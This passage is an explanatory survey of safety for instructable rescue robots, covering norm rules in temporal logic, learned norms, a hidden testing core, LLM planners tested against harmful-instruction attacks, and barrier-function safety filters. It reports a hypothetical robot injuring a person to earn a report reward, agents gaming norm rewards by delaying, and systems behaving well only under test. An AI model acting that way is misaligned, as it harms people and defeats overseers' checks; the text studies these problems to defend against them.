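FLEX's five-second calculation is short compared with the time an instructor needs to notice the problem and describe it. But FLEX uses GPT-4o, which runs in a data centre, so a robot without a connection would need a smaller model on board instead. Nobody knows yet how much worse the three steps would work with a smaller model. Mower and colleagues' framework also supports open-source language models, which makes local use easier.

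Traceability matters most before an action that can't be undone, such as pulling on a beam. The instructor should be able to check what the robot believes about the beam first, and only the readable methods allow this.

A sensible design would combine language models with learned policies. A language model could turn the instructor's words into a readable description, which the robot would repeat for confirmation. If no existing skill fits, the operator could demonstrate the movement once by remote control. The robot would store the recording with the stated conditions for its use, so that it doesn't, for example, use a sliding movement on every door. All these parts exist in some form, but a system that combined them would be subject to the errors of each.

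### Tests outside the laboratory

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and tabletop robot arms. Mower and colleagues tested instruction over a long distance by having an operator in Europe direct a robot in Asia, but the task was to rearrange objects on a table.

SPINE, a planner from the University of Pennsylvania, works in conditions closer to those of a rescue. The user gives the robot a loosely worded mission, and a language model works out the smaller tasks it implies. Researchers tested the planner outdoors on a real robot that had no complete map. The robot mapped the area as it went, and the planner adjusted the plan to what the robot found.

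During such a mission, the robot learns where things are but not how to do anything new, because it chooses from a fixed set of behaviours. If a closed door blocks the way, SPINE can look for another route or ask the user, but the user can't teach it to open the door.

None of these tests shows a person teaching a robot a new skill during a mission in a rescue-like setting. For a simple first test, a fire service could put 12 sliding doors in a training building, have an operator demonstrate how to open the first one by remote control, and count how many of the other 11 the robot opens.

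## Setting rules on what the robot may learn and do

A robot that has learned to push doors open may open one with a fire behind it, which may let the fire spread into the hallway. The instructor knows this risk but probably didn't mention it, because the lesson was about getting into rooms.

### What instructors leave out

Scheutz (2019) argues in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning* that people leave the norms surrounding a task unsaid because they expect the learner to know them already. Someone who tells a robot to build a fence doesn't add that it mustn't dismantle the neighbour's fence for materials, and someone who teaches it to prepare a Thanksgiving dinner doesn't mention that the turkey should already be dead. Human learners fill these gaps with common sense, which a machine doesn't automatically have.

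People may leave out even more when they instruct a robot by speech. Scheutz expects a robot that understands language to seem more humanlike than it is, so people will assume it has background knowledge it lacks and explain less.

Norms cover more than avoiding accidents. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that never hits anything but drives so oddly that other drivers react dangerously.

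In Scheutz's rescue example, a robot is tasked with finding and reporting wounded people. It finds someone who is unhurt, whom it can't report, so it injures the person and then reports them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report earns 100 points and the effort of injuring someone subtracts 5. Injuring the person then has a net benefit of 95, compared with 0 for driving on. The planner calculated correctly, but it had no rule against harming people to achieve its goal.

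Changing the goal to "report everyone you find" would fix this case but not others. Scheutz thinks such behaviour is hard to prevent without explicit constraints on the actions a robot may use. He also asks who should supply these constraints and who is responsible if the robot applies them wrongly.

### Where a limit can apply

Rules can restrict what the robot learns, which plans may use a lesson, or who may change the rules.

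| Limit on | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The robot accepts no lesson on how to ignore a stop command | The robot never acquires the skill |
| Plans | The robot doesn't push hot doors | The robot keeps the skill but can't use it in this situation |
| Changes to the rules | Only the commander may lift the rule about hot doors | Other people can teach the robot but can't remove the protection |

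Most restrictions should apply to the robot's plans rather than to what it learns. If the robot refused to learn how to push doors because some doors are hot, it couldn't open the cool ones either. Limits on learning make more sense for skills that nobody should ever use and for information the robot has no reason to keep. For example, a robot that learns to recognise injured people might also store details about their health, an instance of what Scheutz describes as acquiring more knowledge than intended.

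Limits on who can change the robot's rules must also cover who can give it new facts. Anyone who can make the robot accept that a hot door is cool can get around the rule about hot doors without changing it. According to Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, the robots in Scheutz's laboratory give people different levels of access for this reason, and accept new facts only from trusted people.

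### A rule for hot doors

The commander could add the rule "Always: if the door is hot, do not push it." In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, this becomes:

G(hot(d) → ¬push(d))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment from now on |
| d | Any door |
| hot(d) | Door d is hot |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
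| ¬ | Not |
| push(d) | The robot pushes door d |

The robot breaks this rule only if it pushes a door while the door is hot. This rule allows it to push a cool door or stand in front of a hot one.

Suppose the robot is to search room 3, whose door is hot. Room 2 has a cool door and an open passage into room 3. The planner finds three plans:

- **Direct:** Drive to door 3, push it and search the room.
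- **Detour:** Push door 2, drive through room 2 and enter room 3 through the passage.
- **Report:** Tell the commander that door 3 is hot and continue with room 4.

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it checks whether the action would break a rule. In the direct plan, hot(door 3) and push(door 3) would be true at the same moment, so the planner discards that plan. It keeps the detour because door 2 is cool, and the report because it involves no pushing. If door 3 cools later, the direct plan becomes available again without another lesson.

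The detour also shows that the rule is too narrow. It only covers pushing doors, but if room 3 is on fire, the robot shouldn't enter it through the passage either.

### When the robot can't sense heat

The rule is useless if the robot cannot measure temperature. Many planners treat a statement as false unless they have information that it is true. Without temperature readings, such a planner assumes that no door is hot, so the rule never excludes a plan. The commander may still believe that the robot is protected, which is arguably worse than having no rule.

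It is safer to require evidence that the door is cool:

G(¬measured_cool(d) → ¬push(d))

A robot with a thermal camera can then add a measurement to its plan before it pushes. A robot without one can't push any door until a trusted person confirms that the door is cool. This takes time, but people will notice the missing sensor at the first door rather than at the first fire. Even a measurement may mislead, since a thick door could stay cool on the outside for a while with a fire behind it.

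The choice of verb matters too. The rule forbids pushing, so a robot that has also learned to pull a handle can still open the hot door. The commander could forbid the result instead:

G(hot(d) ∧ closed(d) → X closed(d))

Here, ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next moment". A door that is hot and closed must therefore still be closed at the next moment, no matter how the robot might try to open it.

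This version of the rule fails with what the robot learned in the closed-door experiment, because the robot didn't store that the door is open after a push. Its planner would predict that the hot door stays closed and would therefore allow the push. The missing effect didn't stop the robot from reaching the room, but it would disable the safety rule. The robot needs both versions of the rule until someone completes the description of the push.

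### Forbidding an action or making it expensive

The commander could attach a penalty to the push instead of forbidding it. The planner in *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming* already weighs rewards against costs, so it could treat the penalty as another cost. Suppose finding an injured person is worth 100 points and the penalty for opening a hot door is 50. If there is a 30% chance that someone is behind the door, opening it has an expected value of 30 − 50 = −20, so the robot leaves it closed. At 60%, the expected value is +10, so the robot pushes it open.

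A hard rule gives the same answer in both cases, which makes the robot more predictable but prevents it from considering how likely it is to save someone. A penalty lets the robot take that likelihood into account, but whoever sets the penalty has to anticipate every reward that might outweigh it. For example, if the room might hold three people, a 20% chance of finding all of them is enough to justify the push.

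Rewarding the robot for obeying a rule creates another problem, which Robohub explains using a car and a rule that applies when pedestrians are present. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the car also earns rewards for obeying the rule when there are no pedestrians. It might then learn to delay its arrival to collect more rewards. The researchers showed that, in some scenarios, a learning agent either ignores the norms or delays in this way, whatever rewards they choose. A rescue robot with a badly designed reward could likewise learn to wait in front of cool doors.

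### Learning the norms before the task

A robot that learns by trial and error usually has to break a rule and be penalised before it can learn the rule. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) have a simulated shopper learn the rules first. It watches others to work out which actions are acceptable, then practises the task using only those actions.

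It draws its conclusions separately for each situation:

- If the demonstrators always did the same thing, that action is obligatory.
- If they did different things, all of those actions are permitted.
- Everything else is forbidden unless somebody tells the shopper otherwise.

The researchers tested this in a simulated supermarket, where the shopper had to fetch a basket. The supermarket had 437 possible positions, of which 88 were either inaccessible or already the goal. After 1,000 demonstrations, the shopper had identified a single obligatory action for 278 of the other 349 (80%) and had very little left to learn. It completed the task almost every time from the start of its training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become good at it. These results are averages over 100 runs.

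The difference in violations matters more for a rescue. Violations in the simulation include running into other shoppers, blocking the exit and leaving without paying. An ordinary learner practising the full shopping trip could commit more than 50 per attempt at first, while Scheutz and Little report none for the shopper that learned the norms first.

However, the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learner that had practised fetching the basket 2,500 times, with a penalty for every violation. The method therefore partly moves the violations to the teacher's training, which the comparison doesn't count. This would matter less with human demonstrators who already know the norms.

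The clean record also depends on the strong assumptions that all demonstrators follow the same norms and that every action has its intended result. If the shopper ended up in a position that no demonstrator had visited, it would treat everything there as forbidden and couldn't work out how to leave. This could happen often in a damaged building, where a robot may slip on rubble.

Scheutz and Little therefore also extract more general norms. Their program compares two complete shopping trips, finds the places that both shoppers visited and checks what changed from one place to the next. From this it derives norms that don't depend on where the shelves are: a shopper must at some point take a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. In the same way, a robot that watched firefighters might learn that it must check a door for heat before opening it, provided that "checked for heat" is one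 of the facts it tracks.

The result also shows that such a method can easily treat a habit as a duty. Both observed shoppers bought something, although shoppers in a real supermarket don't have to. Similarly, if firefighters always turn left at the entrance, the robot could learn that turning right is forbidden.

### Learning rules from instruction and examples

Stating a rule is often quicker than demonstrating it. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that lets Baxter, a two-armed robot, learn from both statements and examples. The system stores rules in a readable form such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", meaning that the robot mustn't throw away anything that belongs to somebody.

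In a video demonstration, the robot Baxter is clearing a table when a person stops it by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter concludes that the object belongs to the speaker and that it mustn't throw away this object or any of the speaker's other things. It then predicts that the other red objects have the same owner and leaves them alone.

If the instructor only says which objects the robot may or may not touch, the system looks for a rule that covers the forbidden cases and leaves out the allowed ones. When the instructor states a rule directly, the system may narrow it to fit earlier examples but doesn't widen it. For example, someone who says "Don't touch my stuff" may mean only while they're using it, but rarely means that the robot shouldn't touch anybody's stuff.

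This is sensible for belongings but could go wrong with hot doors. Suppose the instructor once let the robot push a grey door that the sun had warmed, and later forbids it to push hot doors. The system might then apply the rule to all hot doors except grey ones.

Tan and colleagues tested learning rules from examples in a simulation with 20 blocks, three possible owners and three rules. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether an action was allowed.

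| Share of blocks with a known permission | All | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain who owns what | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Robot is uncertain who owns what | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| Robot assumes everything is allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

With few examples or uncertain ownership, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even when their predictions were right. In another test, the robot had to throw away all 20 blocks except those protected by a rule, and a simulated instructor corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 if it had assumed everything was allowed. Six mistakes are acceptable when the robot is handling coloured blocks but would be too many in a building with burning rooms, so an instructor should state safety rules directly.

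The system can also handle uncertainty about whether a rule applies. It follows the rule only if its confidence that the rule applies is above a threshold set by the user. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to somebody and the threshold is 80%, it throws the wallet away. For a rule about fire, the threshold should be far lower, perhaps 5%, because leaving a cool door closed usually does less harm than opening a hot one.

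Another part of the video shows why access control matters. A second person tells Baxter to throw away an object that belongs to the first, and the robot refuses. He then claims that the object is his alone and repeats the order, and the robot obeys. The researchers present this as correct because the rule protects only the first person's property. In a rescue, though, anyone could remove such protection with a false statement.

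### Testing a copy of the robot

A robot with a complete set of rules may still break them after it learns something new. The patent application *Systems And Methods For Ensuring Safe, Norm-conforming And Ethical Behavior* (Scheutz and Arnold, 2020) proposes testing a copy of the robot's control software while the robot keeps working. According to Tufts Now, Scheutz has since received the patent.

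The test runs in a separate program called the ethical core, which sits between the computer's hardware and the software that controls the robot:

1. At a random time, or when an operator asks for it, the core uses the robot's sensor data to build a simulation of its surroundings.
2. It copies the control software, including everything the robot has learned, and connects the copy to the simulation.
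3. It adds a situation that calls for an ethical decision and watches what the copy does.
4. If the copy passes, the core deletes it and the robot carries on. If the copy fails, the core can shut down the robot's control software or take over and bring the robot into a safe state.

The ethical core contains no machine learning, and the control software can't detect it. Scheutz and Arnold want to prevent a system from behaving well only during the test. They also argue that pressing an emergency stop button may be too late, because people press it only after the system has started to misbehave.

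Testing at random times suits a robot that changes gradually, but it works poorly for one that is taught during a mission. If the core runs a test every 30 minutes on average and the robot uses a lesson three minutes after learning it, the robot will usually push the first door before the lesson has been tested. It would be better to test after every lesson, for example with a simulated hot door, and to keep the new skill locked until the copy passes.

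Building the simulation is probably the hardest part. The patent application calls for one so realistic that the copy can't distinguish it from the real world. A robot that has seen only the front of a warped door can't simulate what is holding the door up. The developers may also write the tests themselves, so a test could miss a danger they forgot when they wrote the rules. The application describes a design, so it gives no evidence of how many bad lessons such a test would catch.

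### Deriving rules from the scene

Nobody can write a separate rule for every object in an unknown building. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, which uses a language model to derive rules from six general principles. The principles include never physically harming anyone, never creating or ignoring a hazard, and keeping exits clear.

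The language model writes the rules from these principles, the robot's skills and a list of the objects present. It doesn't have the instruction at this point, so a cleverly worded request can't influence the rules. For a room with two knives, it might write that the robot must never touch a person while holding either of them.

RuleGraph then splits the instruction into parts and removes the harmful ones. It derives a safe goal from the rest and makes a separate plan for each relevant rule. A program checks whether the robot can physically carry out each plan, and a language model checks whether the plan obeys its rule. If a plan fails, RuleGraph revises it, for up to seven rounds in total. It then merges the plans in pairs, checking every merged plan against the combined rules, until only one plan is left.

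The researchers compared RuleGraph with two earlier safety systems, RoboGuard and SafePlan, on two test sets. One contained 70 purely harmful instructions, and the other 97 longer ones, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a harmful one. An instruction counted as handled correctly if the system refused everything harmful and completed everything else.

| System | Harmful set: attack succeeded | Harmful set: handled correctly | Mixed set: attack succeeded | Mixed set: handled correctly |
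|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless test instructions, so its safety doesn't come from refusing everything. When attackers could see each system's internal decisions and adapt to them, RoboGuard let through 10% of the harmful instructions and SafePlan 8.6%, but RuleGraph still let none through.

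None of the 97 attempted attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. A system that fails 3% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. The researchers don't claim that RuleGraph can prevent every attack.

Two of the 97 attacks succeeded in a version that checked all the rules together instead of separately, but a difference of two could easily be chance. The share of instructions handled correctly also fell from 83.5% to 67.0%, which is better evidence that the separate plans help.

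RoboGuard's failures show that a logical formula can be precise but wrong. One instruction told the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. RoboGuard's language model wrote the rule G(!switchoff(oven)), where "!" means "not". This forbids the robot to turn the oven off, although the danger was leaving it on. RoboGuard enforced the wrong rule and accepted the whole plan. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to an incorrect rule of this kind. A hot-door rule could fail in the same way if the model wrote "close" instead of "push", so a person should check the translation before the robot relies on it.

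One weakness of RuleGraph is that, before planning, it drops any rule that would make a legitimate part of the instruction impossible. If the language model classifies "search room 3" as legitimate without accounting for the room's only door being hot, RuleGraph might drop the rule that would have stopped the robot. Later checks use only the remaining rules, although the goal check could still detect the danger.

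It also needs a lot of computation. With eight relevant rules, merging in pairs takes up to 15 plans (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), which at seven rounds each could mean 105 rounds of planning and judging before the robot moves. In the main tests, it relied on GPT-4o and a ready-made list of objects, as FLEX did, and a rescue robot may have neither.

### When two rules conflict

Suppose the robot must not open hot doors but must reach anyone who calls for help, and someone calls from behind a hot door. No plan satisfies both rules, so a planner that treats them as absolute returns nothing.

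When a robot cannot obey every rule, one solution is to give each violation a weight and choose the plan with the lowest total, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls minimum-violation synthesis. Scheutz's group has used a similar method in which, according to Scheutz and Little, the robot suspends the smallest set of norms for the shortest possible time and obeys all the others. The group also developed a way to infer the weights from the behaviour of people who follow the norms, but these methods were practical only in small environments.

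When rules are weighted, several minor violations can outweigh a serious one. If the penalty is 10 points for opening a hot door and 4 for missing a radio report, the robot will open the door to avoid missing three reports. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a strict ranking instead. The robot first minimizes violations of the most important rule and considers the next rule only to choose between plans that are equally good on the first. If the door rule ranks above the reporting rule, the robot won't open the door to avoid missing reports, however many it would miss.

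A strict ranking can also be too rigid. If the rule defines "hot" as 50 degrees or more, the robot would give up everything less important to avoid opening a door at 51 degrees. The best compromise is probably to rank the few rules that protect lives above all others and use weights for the rest.

Neither method settles the case of the voice behind the hot door, because both rules protect lives. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) mentions laws under which a robot may disobey an operator if a human life is in danger, but here lives may be at risk on both sides of the door. The robot should report the conflict and let the commander decide. If it has no radio link, it needs to have been told before the mission which rule comes first.

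### When no rule applies

A robot also needs a default for situations that nobody thought of. Baxter may do anything that no rule forbids, so a forgotten rule can cause an accident. The simulated shopper may do only what it has seen or been told is acceptable, and a forgotten rule can stop the search instead.

When no rule covers an action, the default could depend, as with refusals, on whether the robot can undo it. The robot would then ask before opening, lifting or cutting something. In the Tufts Now article, Scheutz recommends starting with the law and broad principles such as not killing or stealing, then adding local norms. This leaves fewer situations without any rule, though somebody still has to work out how a principle applies in a particular case, such as whether the robot may open a certain door.

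Arnold and Scheutz (2022) doubt in *Extended Norms* that either learned preferences or explicit norms are enough for real work with people. For a rescue team, it may be more realistic to have the robot and the commander complete the rules together during the mission.

### The spirit of a norm

A robot can follow a rule exactly without serving the rule's purpose. Under a rule against pushing hot doors, a robot could still break the window next to one to look inside, which may give the fire more air. The rule would also keep the robot out of a room that isn't burning if the sun had heated its metal door.

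In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that learning from rewards alone doesn't capture a norm's purpose well enough for robots that interact with people in real time. They recommend combining learning from data with common-sense reasoning. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh (2023) go further, arguing that autonomous systems should depart from a norm when following it blindly would lead to a worse result.

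This flexibility carries a risk. According to the University of Hamburg's *Project Idea*, an AI system that ignores the purpose of a rule may follow it blindly, and one that misunderstands the purpose may revise the rule badly. For example, a robot that wrongly attributes a door's heat to the sun could open the door onto a fire and still give a reasonable explanation for doing so.

A cautious solution would be to store the purpose with the rule and let the robot use it only to become more careful. With the note "so that the fire doesn't spread", the robot could work out that it shouldn't break the window either. To open the sun-warmed metal door, it would have to tell the commander why it thinks the rule doesn't apply and wait for permission. If it had no radio link, it would have to leave the door closed, even if someone were lying behind it.

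## Limiting the robot's movements while it acts

A robot can carry out a permitted action too fast, too close to somebody, or in a scene that has changed since the planner approved the action. For example, a planner that follows the hot-door rule will let the robot push a cool door, but its check doesn't cover how fast the robot pushes or whether a survivor sits down against the other side a minute later.

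Some dangerous movements don't break any limit at first. The fundamental problem of safety-critical control, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that an action that looks harmless now can lead to a state in which catastrophe is unavoidable. For example, a robot driving quickly towards a stairwell may still be well away from the edge when it becomes too late to brake.

### A filter below every skill

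Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into three parts. A monitor checks whether a command keeps the robot safe, a fallback controller can keep it safe if the command doesn't, and an intervention scheme determines what replaces the command. The simplest scheme switches to the fallback at the last moment. This interferes least, but the robot may jerk back and forth at the limit. Other schemes search for the safe command closest to the original, which gives smoother movement.

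The filter works the same way however the robot learned a skill, so it checks a push that an instructor taught three minutes ago just as it checks one that the manufacturer programmed. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a filter that can be combined with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, because it needs only the proposed command, the robot's current state and a model of how the robot moves. Wang and colleagues cite a four-legged robot whose filter protected learned controllers, conventional ones and remote control by a person, without prior access to any of them.

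A filter can block a movement, whereas the preferences that FLEX learns only make a path less attractive. But a filter enforces only the limits it has. If it had a limit on speed but none on heat, it would let the robot push a hot door slowly, so it doesn't replace the rules on plans.

### Keeping half a metre from a person

Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is zero or positive as long as the robot is safe. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and d is its distance from them in metres:

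h = d − 0.5

At 2 metres, h is 1.5. At 0.5 metres it is 0, and any closer it is negative. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that keeps h from becoming negative. In its simplest form, it is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here, dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets the robot use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but only slowly when it is small. If the person stands still and the robot drives straight towards them at speed v, the distance shrinks by v every second, so dh/dt = −v. The condition then becomes a speed limit:

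v ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

With α = 0.8 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the person | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 | 1.2 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0.25 | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The filter picks the permitted speed closest to the one the skill commands. If the skill commands 1 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 1.75 metres away, then slows it more and more as it gets closer. A robot that always drives at the maximum permitted speed takes about 2.2 seconds to get from 2 metres to 0.75 metres, and never reaches 0.5 metres. With α = 2, it could still move at 0.5 m/s at 0.75 metres, so it would brake later and harder.

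### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation is accurate only if the measured distance is. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.2 metres, the robot stops 0.3 metres from the person while measuring 0.5. Delay has a similar effect, because a robot driving at 1.2 m/s travels another 0.36 metres if it reacts 0.3 seconds late.

The speed limit also assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the formula requires, which is nearly 1 m/s² when it is 2 metres from the person. If it manages only 0.4 m/s² on loose rubble, it needs 1.8 metres to stop from 1.2 m/s and comes to rest 20 centimetres from the person, even if it brakes as hard as it can from the start. Wang and colleagues list hard limits on what the motors and brakes can do among the biggest weaknesses of classical barrier functions.

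Finally, the person may move. If they walk towards the robot at 1 m/s, this speed comes off the robot's allowance:

v ≤ 0.8 × (d − 0.5) − 1

At 2 metres from a person, the robot may now approach at only 0.2 m/s, and at 1.5 metres it has to back away at 0.2 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, the robot then has no permitted command left. Someone stumbling out of a smoky room could easily cause this.

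The method can tolerate small errors. Ames and colleagues show that the condition also drives the robot back towards the safe region if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, with disturbances, the guarantee holds for a larger region that contains the safe one. A designer can allow for this by requiring 0.7 metres where 0.5 is needed, but must first estimate how large the disturbances will be.

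### Reachability analysis and predictive filters

Reachability analysis asks from which states the robot can still avoid an accident if it reacts as well as possible. With braking of 0.4 m/s per second, a robot approaching a stationary person can stop in time if

v ≤ √(2 × 0.4 × (d − 0.5))

This gives 1.1 m/s at 2 metres and 0.45 m/s at 0.75 metres, so the barrier function above was slightly too permissive far away and stricter than necessary close up.

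For more complicated robots, a computer has to calculate these states on a grid, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six quantities. Their simplified car already needs five: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate.

A predictive filter instead simulates the next few moments at every step and accepts a command only if the robot would still have a safe way to continue. This takes more computing time during the mission, but the filter can include a new obstacle or limit immediately, whereas most of the other methods do their main calculation before the robot sets out. The filter also depends heavily on its model of the robot. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make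 such a filter fail, and add a way for it to recover.

### Turning a sentence into a limit

Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, used a predictive filter to let people set limits in ordinary language. Their wheeled robot processes an instruction such as "Don't go under the standing desk" in three stages:

1. **Translation.** GPT-4o fills in a form with the type of limit, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum driving and turning speeds. It turns vague instructions, such as being quiet around a bed, into limits on place or speed.
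2. **Grounding.** One image-recognition program finds the object by name but outlines it only roughly. Another draws exact outlines without naming anything. The system keeps the exact outlines that overlap enough with the rough one, adds distances from a depth camera and marks the area on a map. The mark stays there when the object leaves the camera's view.
3. **Enforcement.** At each step, the filter simulates 50 possible sequences of movements, then another 50 around the best one so far. It scores each sequence by the moment at which the robot comes closest to breaking a limit. If the requested movement leaves too little margin, the filter replaces it.

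The completed form, like a lesson in DIARC, is short enough to read back over the radio. When the researchers gave GPT-4o each of 12 instructions five times, it filled in the form correctly in 52 of the 60 trials and asked for clarification in the other eight.

They then tested the whole system in 12 simulated environments, with five runs per instruction and 35 seconds per run to reach the goal. A run was successful if the robot reached the goal and stayed within every limit. The last column shows the results for a filter that only prevented collisions.

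| Type of instruction | Runs | Kept the instructed limit | Success | Success, collisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 25 | 100% | 92% | 52% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Move slowly near something | 30 | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Several limits at once | 15 | 93% | 73% | 20% |
| Vague warnings, such as being careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

In another 20 runs, the robot had to avoid places such as a swimming pool or a rug, and it always did. Overall, it broke the instructed limit in about three of 110 runs. With Safe-Lang, an earlier language-based method that the researchers combined with their own controller, the robot kept out of the forbidden places in 70% of the runs.

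These rates are probably too optimistic for a damaged building, since the simulated sensors and position estimates were perfect. The route planner also received the forbidden areas, so the results don't show how much the filter contributed by itself. Feng and colleagues point out that the filter has no formal guarantee of lasting safety, because it tests only a sample of movements, and only over a short time ahead. They rely on the robot being able to stop within a few steps.

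The physical test consisted of one instruction in one cluttered office. The robot drove around the standing desk even though its depth images were noisy and its position estimate drifted. The collision filter let it try to pass under the desk, and Safe-Lang marked such a large area that the robot ran out of time.

In both the simulation and the office, the instruction arrived before the robot moved. The filter can accept new limits at any time, but the tests don't show what happens if someone forbids the space under the desk while the robot is already there. Such a late instruction is quite likely in a rescue, where people often notice a danger only after the robot has driven into it.

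### A filter that learns from images

A robot arm has more ways to hit something, because its elbow can knock over a bottle even when its gripper is far away. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a neural network to judge an arm's movements directly from camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". This network is a "latent" filter because it uses the internal representation of π0.5, the vision-language-action model mentioned earlier, and has no map or readable form.

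One part of the network estimates how close a movement will eventually bring the arm to breaking the limit. If the estimated margin is too small, the filter generates alternative movements and, from those that seem safe, selects the one closest to the original. The network learned to make these estimates by reinforcement learning in simulation.

In one task, the arm placed a block in a goal area, and in the other it wiped dirt off a table. It had to avoid one or two of three objects: a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. The researchers tested the arm on the same 50 scenes with their filter, with no filter, and with separate filters for each object. Reaching the goal counted as a success even if the arm collided with something on the way.

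| Using camera images | Block: success | Block: collisions | Wiping: dirt removed | Wiping: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 76% | 62% | 84% |
| Separate filter per object | 54% | 56% | 6.4% | 58% |
| One filter with language | 40% | 46% | 6.4% | 72% |

The language filter prevented some collisions, but the arm still hit a forbidden object in almost half of the block runs and wiped hardly anything in the wiping task. Better object recognition alone wouldn't solve this. When the researchers gave the filter the exact position of every object, the collision rate stayed at 46% in the block task and fell to 48% in the wiping task.

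A separate test shows that the filter does respond to the name. The researchers steered the arm towards one of two objects. In the block task, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52% and 60%. The name made little difference for these objects, which is a serious weakness in a building full of unfamiliar things.

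Training also needs a reliable way to tell when the arm has broken a limit. Tabbara and colleagues used exact distances from the simulator. They also tested whether vision-language models could detect violations from images, but the most accurate of the 11 models detected only 56% of them.

The navigation filter looks much more reliable, but its task was easier. Its robot moved on a flat floor and could brake almost at once, while the arm sometimes blocked the camera's view of the objects it had to avoid. For now, a rescue team would probably do better with readable limits, even if they cover fewer types of danger.

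### Hazards that nobody listed

Both filters work only if someone mentions the danger. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot should stay safe even in situations its developers didn't anticipate, including when it can't finish its task. Their position paper contains no new experiments, but it explains well how components that work correctly can still cause an accident.

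In the paper's main example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. Keeping the robot's arm a minimum distance from the pitcher doesn't help, because moving the lamp can still pull the pitcher off the table by the cord. In a damaged building, a cable under the rubble could connect a chair to a shelf in the same way.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't see where the cord goes should look from another angle or ask. If it still can't tell, it should leave the lamp alone or move it only in a way that is safe in both cases. They propose testing this by changing only the path of the cord and checking whether the robot behaves differently.

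A robot also needs to remember what has happened. If it is interrupted while rinsing paint out of a cloth, the cloth is still dirty when the next task starts. Tsai and colleagues want the resulting restriction on the robot to remain until there is evidence that this particular cloth is clean. For a rescue robot, "door 2 is cool" should expire after a few minutes, because a fire can spread.

Trials of a system called CORE suggest that recognising hazards is harder than enforcing limits. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the system's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place. None came from failing to enforce a correct boundary, so a better filter wouldn't have helped.

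### Wrong objects and stalled robots

If the robot mistakes a gas bottle for a bucket, it applies no limit and may drive into the bottle, while the opposite mistake makes it take a pointless detour or get stuck. A larger safety margin makes the robot less likely to hit a bottle whose position it has misjudged, but also blocks more routes.

Suppose a gas bottle 0.3 metres wide stands against the wall of a corridor 1.2 metres wide, leaving 0.9 metres clear. A robot half a metre wide can pass if it has to keep a margin of 0.25 metres from the bottle. With a margin of 0.5 metres, only 0.4 metres remain, and the robot can't reach anybody beyond the bottle.

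Such stalls were common in Feng and colleagues' tests. When warnings were vague, the robot failed to reach the goal in 20% of runs because it had marked too large an area, and in another 20% because the filter kept overriding the controller even though a safe path existed. With Tabbara and colleagues' filter, the robot arm often jittered in front of an obstacle because the filter kept blocking the same movement command from the controller. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that adding a filter can cause such failures even if the original controller would always reach its target.

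The robot could treat a stall as a failed plan. If the filter has blocked it for, say, ten seconds, the planner could look for another route. If there is none, the robot could report which limit is in the way. A report such as "I can't pass the gas bottle with half a metre to spare" gives the instructor something to decide, unlike "Path blocked".

### When stopping is dangerous

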